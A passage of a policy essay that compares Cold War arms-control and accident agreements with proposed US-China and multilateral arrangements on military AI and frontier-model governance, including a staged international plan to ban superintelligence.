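In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The Soviet government wanted the Act largely because it accepted Europe's post-war borders, a reason unrelated to accidents. Governments later expanded the rules several times. The latest version, the Vienna Document of 2011, also provides for inspections and yearly exchanges of information about armed forces.

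In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna rules to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border, and said it got no answer. Russia invaded that month. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its forces, as War on the Rocks recounts. The rules were never likely to stop a deliberate invasion, but War on the Rocks suggests that a country's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning.

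The other members could keep exchanging information without Russia, whereas a two-country channel stops when either side leaves. This advantage of a larger group was limited here, because Russia's forces were the ones that most worried the other members.

### Limits between two countries and among many

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them, with inspectors watching. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. Trump also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

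New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Without inspections, compliance became harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that the warhead limit may have been slightly exceeded for parts of 2024.

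New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. His administration wanted an agreement that also dealt with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage and said that the two larger nuclear powers should make cuts first.

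These treaties lasted about 31 and 15 years, so two rivals can agree on limits. Having few members made the treaties simpler to negotiate, but it became a reason to abandon them once a third country mattered more.

A large membership doesn't rule out limits either. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon, and 193 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Negotiations took more than a decade in a Geneva forum that works by consensus. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that all declared stocks had been destroyed, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. The talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a limit.

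### The cyber understanding of 2015

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal business secrets by cyber means for commercial gain. The promise restricted how each country could use a capability, so it was closer to an arms limit than to an accident agreement. But it was a political commitment without inspectors, and the two governments reached it while the United States was threatening sanctions.

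In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it believed operated from China or otherwise served Chinese interests. FireEye found that their successful break-ins had become much less frequent, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Those charges might have reduced the intrusions, as might the reorganisation of China's forces.

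Other evidence suggested that China had not kept its promise. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the promise. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking it, and the next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign for Chinese intelligence. China denied the accusations.

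Security companies can count only the break-ins they detect, so some of the fall might reflect more careful hackers. Whether a theft broke the promise also depended on its motive. The promise allowed a Chinese group to steal the design of an aircraft engine for the air force, which was ordinary espionage, but not to give the same design to a manufacturer. An outsider who saw only the theft could not tell whether it was a violation.

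G20 leaders adopted almost the same promise two months later. Going from two parties to twenty was apparently no great obstacle, perhaps because the promise was so hard to enforce.

### Summits on military AI outside the UN

Governments have also tried to agree on military AI in large groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose voluntary texts cover topics such as testing and human responsibility. These texts are in some ways more demanding than an accident channel, but they don't ban anything.

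| Summit | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports the endorsements by the two powers. Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026) gives the figure of 35 out of 85 countries attending. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Pakistan, but not Russia or India.

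The subject hardly changed between the three summits, and the number of countries did not grow enough to explain why the United States and China dropped out. Politics changed much more, and several people at the 2026 meeting told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

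The United States also led its own effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, governments should test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version, in February 2023, included human control over nuclear weapons. The version that other countries endorsed that November left this out, although the United States and China jointly affirmed much the same principle a year later.

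### What the cases suggest

| Agreement | Reached? | Right states? | Used or kept? | Survived a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention | In five months | Yes | Contacts worked in 2011, but no country reported the 2017 release | Yes |
| Pacific naval code | After 14 years | Navies, but not coast guards | In routine encounters | Yes, on paper |
| UN cyber directory | After 11 years | Just under half of UN members at launch | Tested, but no known use in a crisis | Too new to judge |
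| Vienna Document | Yes | Yes | Ukraine's 2022 request reportedly unanswered | Russia stopped sharing in 2023 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | At first, but not China | Missiles destroyed, later accusations | Ended in 2019 |
| New START | Yes | At first, but not China | Mostly | Suspended in 2023, expired in 2026 |
| Obama–Xi cyber understanding | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful by 2018 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | After more than a decade | Nearly all | Declared stocks destroyed, some violations | Yes |
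| REAIM and Political Declaration | Yes | Fewer major powers over time | Hard to tell | The two powers left REAIM's latest text |

The strongest evidence that the subject matters comes from the day New START expired. American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed that day to restore the high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported. They also reportedly discussed an informal six-month extension of the treaty's limits, but announced none. The talks were mainly about peace in Ukraine, which may have made a military dialogue unusually attractive. Even so, the same two governments reached an agreement only on the easier subject.

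In Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Putin likewise promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no talks on limits and set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But a promise to talk is easy to make. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five long-established nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

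The number of countries seems to affect how quickly they agree more than whether they can agree. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to handle questions about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk centres. UN experts first mentioned national contacts the same month, but the UN didn't open its directory of them until 11 years later. At sea, the Americans and Soviets took four years to get from the first proposal to a signature, while the Pacific navies took 14. In both comparisons, though, the larger group also had less to build on. The two nuclear risk centres already existed in 2013, while the UN had to create its directory from scratch.

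A disaster can greatly speed up agreement, as it did with the nuclear accident convention. Sixty-two countries drafted it in less time than most agreements between two countries have taken. The American–Soviet hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the US–Chinese rules for encounters came three months after a close pass near Hainan. But after the 2001 collision near the same island, the two countries adopted no new rules of conduct for 13 years. In the faster cases, governments already had a proposal or some existing rules to work from when the disaster or crisis happened. A government that expects a serious AI accident might therefore benefit from having a draft agreement ready.

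The cases suggest that the subject matters more than the number of countries in explaining whether rivals agree at all. They don't support the idea that accident agreements need few members. But a modest subject isn't always enough, since the United States and China both stayed out of the mild text at A Coruña.

### Problems with the comparison

The cases number fewer than 20, and they differ in more than their subject and the number of countries involved. Some followed a disaster, some are legally binding, and some came when relations were improving. If each of these five features is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so many of them have no case.

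The choice of cases also affects the answer. Limits among many countries would look nearly hopeless if the Chemical Weapons Convention were left out, and more achievable if the treaties on nuclear testing and non-proliferation were added. Reactor accidents are also an imperfect match for military ones, because the main danger from a reactor accident is fallout rather than a mistaken war.

Another problem is that governments tend to choose agreements they expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued. Suppose governments consider 100 accident agreements and 100 limits. They sign 60 of the first and 20 of the second, and nine out of ten of those signed in each group last. A researcher who looked only at signed agreements would find both kinds equally durable and might conclude that the subject made no difference, even though accident agreements were three times as likely to be signed. A better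 comparison would include the proposals that governments dropped, but many of those never become public.

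## Whom does a two-country agreement leave out, and can it grow into a wider one?

The American–Chinese incident channel is for events that one government can explain and the other might misread. Many AI accidents and attacks will not fit that description, because the people responsible or harmed will be in third countries. Rivals have sometimes brought other countries into an agreement, most successfully on nuclear weapons, but they usually had to ask little of the newcomers or offer them something in return.

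### What two governments cannot settle alone

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs, and the new channel would connect only the United States and China. Many of the other pairs have little to fear from each other, and some of the dangerous ones already have hotlines. But a US-China channel could not have helped India explain the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, and it would not help if a software error sent a drone across the same border. The United States and China also cannot promise human control on behalf of Russia, Israel or any other country that makes its own autonomous weapons.

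Accidents may also harm countries outside the agreement. Suppose an American company's AI agent shuts down a port in Kenya. China is unlikely to mistake this for an attack on itself, so the US government has no military reason to use the channel. The published terms don't entitle Kenya to a warning either. By contrast, the 1986 nuclear accident convention requires the government responsible for a reactor accident to inform any other country the accident could affect.

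Private warnings between the two powers could put others at a disadvantage. If an American laboratory found a flaw that let attackers take over a widely used model, the United States might tell China, and both might protect their own networks while hospitals in other countries kept using the flawed version. Keeping the flaw secret for a short time makes sense while developers prepare a fix, since an announcement would also inform attackers, but those outside the agreement could not insist that the secrecy be brief.

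The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank paper, suggests that both governments commit to publishing their research on controlling AI. Even if only the United States did so, Chinese developers might build the published methods into models that anyone can download. This would spread safety techniques to third countries, though not warnings about particular flaws. The paper also describes a gap in American policy. Washington has restricted the release of some leading American models under a framework that exempts downloadable Chinese ones. Even a joint standard would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

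Terrorists and criminals need only access to a capable model to misuse AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Kyle Chan thinks the two governments could do a good deal about this. They could agree on when models should refuse requests about cyberattacks and weapons, and share information about people who have tried to misuse models. A hotline would help if attackers disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

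Zheng Lefeng, writing in the same collection, considers American–Chinese cooperation necessary but not sufficient. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. Attackers could move to the country with the weakest rules, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". Chan uses almost the same argument to support common American–Chinese guidelines, so the two disagree mainly about how many countries the guidelines must cover.

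Qi Haotian says AI tools for designing organisms are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, and those laboratories could be anywhere. Qi would still start with small steps between the United States and China, since practice can build trust that declarations cannot. Michael O'Hanlon is more doubtful about the whole project, because computers and biological laboratories are much harder to spot than missile bases.

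Other countries would gain most from joint safety standards that apply before a model is released, but Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any. Suppose AI causes 100 serious accidents a year, of which 90 involve a model from an American or Chinese developer but only 50 involve an operator in either country. Safety tests before release that prevented half of the 90 would leave 55 accidents. Rules for operators that prevented half of the 50 would leave 75. An incident channel would prevent none, although it might stop a few from starting a conflict.

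### Who gets a say

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, objects that the United States and China have "built a private room for themselves". It accepts that their channel may prevent miscalculation, but warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could turn into writing rules for everyone else. It argues that India should use its influence now, before anyone has defined an AI incident. Otherwise the two powers might choose the definition themselves and present it to other countries as settled.

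This is still a prediction, because the channel binds no other country and the two governments have not published a definition even for their own use. It is plausible, though, because if every leading laboratory reported incidents on an American–Chinese form, a government that wanted reports from those laboratories would find it hard to insist on a different form.

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), a mostly Chinese group, make a similar complaint in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. They state that bilateral agreements and regional blocs have weakened common international rules. But the passage is mainly about export controls and exclusive groups with their own standards, and it gives no example of an accident agreement that did so. Elsewhere the report mentions the 2024 American–Chinese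 statement on nuclear weapons with approval. The report is more persuasive about the danger of gaps, since lax regulation in one country can create a risk for all. It cites a survey of 40 countries, of which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety.

On 21 September 2026, a few days before the White House announced the incident channel, a group of mostly middle-sized powers made their own proposal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders as its first signatories. They came from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Union, through the president of its Commission. The Call asks for three things:

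- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The last of these would fill a gap in the American–Chinese plan. If tests showed that a new model could take over power grids, the institution could call a meeting before any accident happened, and countries without such models would take part. But the Call leaves the thresholds to be set later. It also does not define a serious incident or specify who would receive reports and how quickly, so its reporting provisions are as incomplete as those of the American–Chinese channel.

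Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like an AI body modelled on the IAEA, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, and hopes that the United States and China will join. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who drafted the Call with Stubb, sees the G7 and G20 groups of large economies as more focused places to advance the idea. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause in AI development.

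UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported. But Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing their existing laws on AI and hacking. That would help some third countries without any new agreement, since a company that feared prosecution at home would have to be more careful everywhere.

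### Why nothing works without the two powers

Defenders of two-country talks can reply that the Call's signatories have very little of what they want to control. The United States and China house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist. Even if the 20 countries agreed on rules for pre-release testing, they would still depend on American and Chinese companies to follow them. Other important countries, including Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, were also missing at the launch.

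The United States and China must both take part, but that doesn't mean they should decide alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider both countries essential to any deal, but estimate that if only those two stopped developing more capable AI, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

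The concentration may not last either. Yoshua Bengio and others urged mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together in a 2025 proposal, described in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). If those economies succeeded, they would have more influence over the rules, and a two-country agreement would cover less of the danger.

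A modest agreement could also start with more than two countries. Xinhua reported that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

### Opening a treaty to everyone

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest case of a few rivals agreeing on a text and then inviting everyone else to sign it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections they needed to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the negotiation and finished a treaty in Moscow in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

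The three governments signed on 5 August and opened the treaty to others three days later. Countries could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, which avoided quarrels over which governments were legitimate. East Germany signed in Moscow, for example, and Taiwan in Washington. About 100 countries had signed by the time the treaty took effect that October.

Most of the countries that joined the test ban treaty had no nuclear weapons to test, so they gave up little and could hope for less radioactive fallout. France and China, which would have had to stop testing in the atmosphere, refused to join and continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively. China's government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, much as critics now object to an AI duopoly.

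In October 2007 the United States and Russia tried to widen the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by jointly inviting other countries to give up their ground-launched missiles in the ranges it banned. None accepted, because countries such as China, India and Pakistan relied heavily on these missiles, while the United States and Russia had other ways to reach distant targets.

The agreement that Washington and Beijing could most easily open to other countries is their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have already made similar promises, and countries without nuclear weapons would give up nothing by joining. However, the two powers would first have to put the statement into a single joint text, and Russia might still refuse to sign. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is further from being ready for other countries to join, because no public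 document contains it.

### Copying an agreement pair by pair

The 1972 naval agreement spread differently. Other countries could not join it, but they signed separate versions with Moscow. Britain did so in 1986, other NATO members followed over the next few years, and Japan and South Korea signed theirs with Russia in the 1990s.

This began slowly, with the British version coming 14 years later, but each new agreement was fairly simple. The negotiators had a text that two navies had tested, and their countries' ships met Soviet forces often enough to need an agreement. No country had to wait for the others, and a quarrel between Moscow and one government did not have to stop Moscow's yearly meetings with the rest.

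The number of agreements grows quickly if every country needs one with every other. Ten countries would need 45. If the United States and China each made an agreement with the other eight, and one with each other, there would be only 17, but those eight would have none with one another. The copies of the naval agreement had the same limit, because each connected a country only to Moscow.

States that copy an earlier agreement can also leave out its useful parts. The American–Chinese maritime agreement of 1998, for example, kept the yearly meetings but left out the rules for ships and aircraft.

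An AI incident channel between the United States and China would be fairly easy for other states to copy. Japan could adopt the same message form with China, and India could do so with Pakistan. But the United States and China would first need to publish the form and show that it worked, and neither has yet said who would answer a message.

### Sponsoring a treaty together

Two rivals can also write a draft together and take it to a larger negotiation. On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the 18-nation disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. They had first settled a long dispute over whether NATO allies such as West Germany could share control of nuclear weapons. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two countries had not yet agreed on it.

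The treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from having them. To win support, the sponsors had to strengthen a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, accept a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, and replace unlimited duration with a first term of 25 years. The UN General Assembly endorsed the revised text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty took effect in 1970.

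About 190 countries eventually joined, including France and China in 1992. India did not, because it objected that the treaty gave existing nuclear powers different duties from everyone else. It later built nuclear weapons, as did Pakistan. The fear that two powers will write rules for others therefore has a serious precedent in India's history, although many countries judged that the same treaty made them safer.

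A proposal sponsored by two powers can still fail to become a wider treaty. In Geneva in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nobody was known to have such weapons, so many delegations thought the ban unimportant. Sweden and others wanted to add a ban on attacks against nuclear power plants. The talks went on for years and produced no treaty.

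For AI, the immediate obstacle to this approach is the American attitude to the UN. Xinhua reported that Trump used a September 2026 appearance there to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Zheng would like Washington and Beijing to raise misuse by non-state actors in the UN's AI panel and Dialogue, but those bodies can't discuss military uses. The G20 may be a more realistic place to agree on a shared definition of an incident, because the United States and China both accepted a statement on AI there in September.

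### A staged plan for AI

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how cooperation between the United States and China might grow into a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They use the word to mean AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, whereas the American government uses it for all AI. They present the path from cooperation to a ban as hypothetical and say the political will for the final agreement does not yet exist.

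The first stage includes joint declarations, limited exchanges of information and early research on verification. In the second, officials set up secure communication lines, tell each other about large training runs in advance and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems. Other countries begin to make similar disclosures on the same forms. In the third stage, governments negotiate limits and test ways to check how each country uses its AI chips. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving the safety problems and, if that succeeds, the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

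| Existing measure | Closest stage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement (2024) | One | A wider promise, such as no first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals |
| AI dialogue (2026) | One | Regular exchange of data on AI development and hardware |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | One | A joint written declaration |
| AI incident channel (2026) | Two | A public sign that it has opened |
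| Call for Control (2026) | Two, as a declaration by many states | The United States and China |

No existing measure belongs to the third stage, and progress through the first two would not necessarily lead to it. China would learn little from incident reports about how many chips an American laboratory was using, or for what. To find that out, the governments would need inspections or new monitoring technology, which would pose the same risks to their secrets that make arms limits rare.

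The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging, since the hotline preceded the test ban by about six weeks and the 1971 accidents agreement preceded the first missile limits by eight months. But the missile crisis had frightened both governments before they agreed to the hotline and the test ban, and the 1971 agreement and the missile limits came out of the same negotiations. The accident agreements may have helped a little without being the main reason for the test ban or the missile limits.

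The draft sets severe limits. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and would require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The plan would also formalize the feared duopoly. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could amend the agreement by consensus. The council could admit others, but ordinary members could only recommend changes. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could respond faster to changes in technology, and they expect the two powers'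 influence to bring in nearly every other country.

Judging by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a wider agreement may at best include nearly every country. Three countries that never joined it have nuclear weapons, and so does North Korea, which joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has remained useful despite these exceptions. A ban on superintelligence could not work with as many exceptions if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. Missing countries would do much less harm to an accident-reporting agreement, because a warning between India and Pakistan would still be worth having even if North Korea never sent one.
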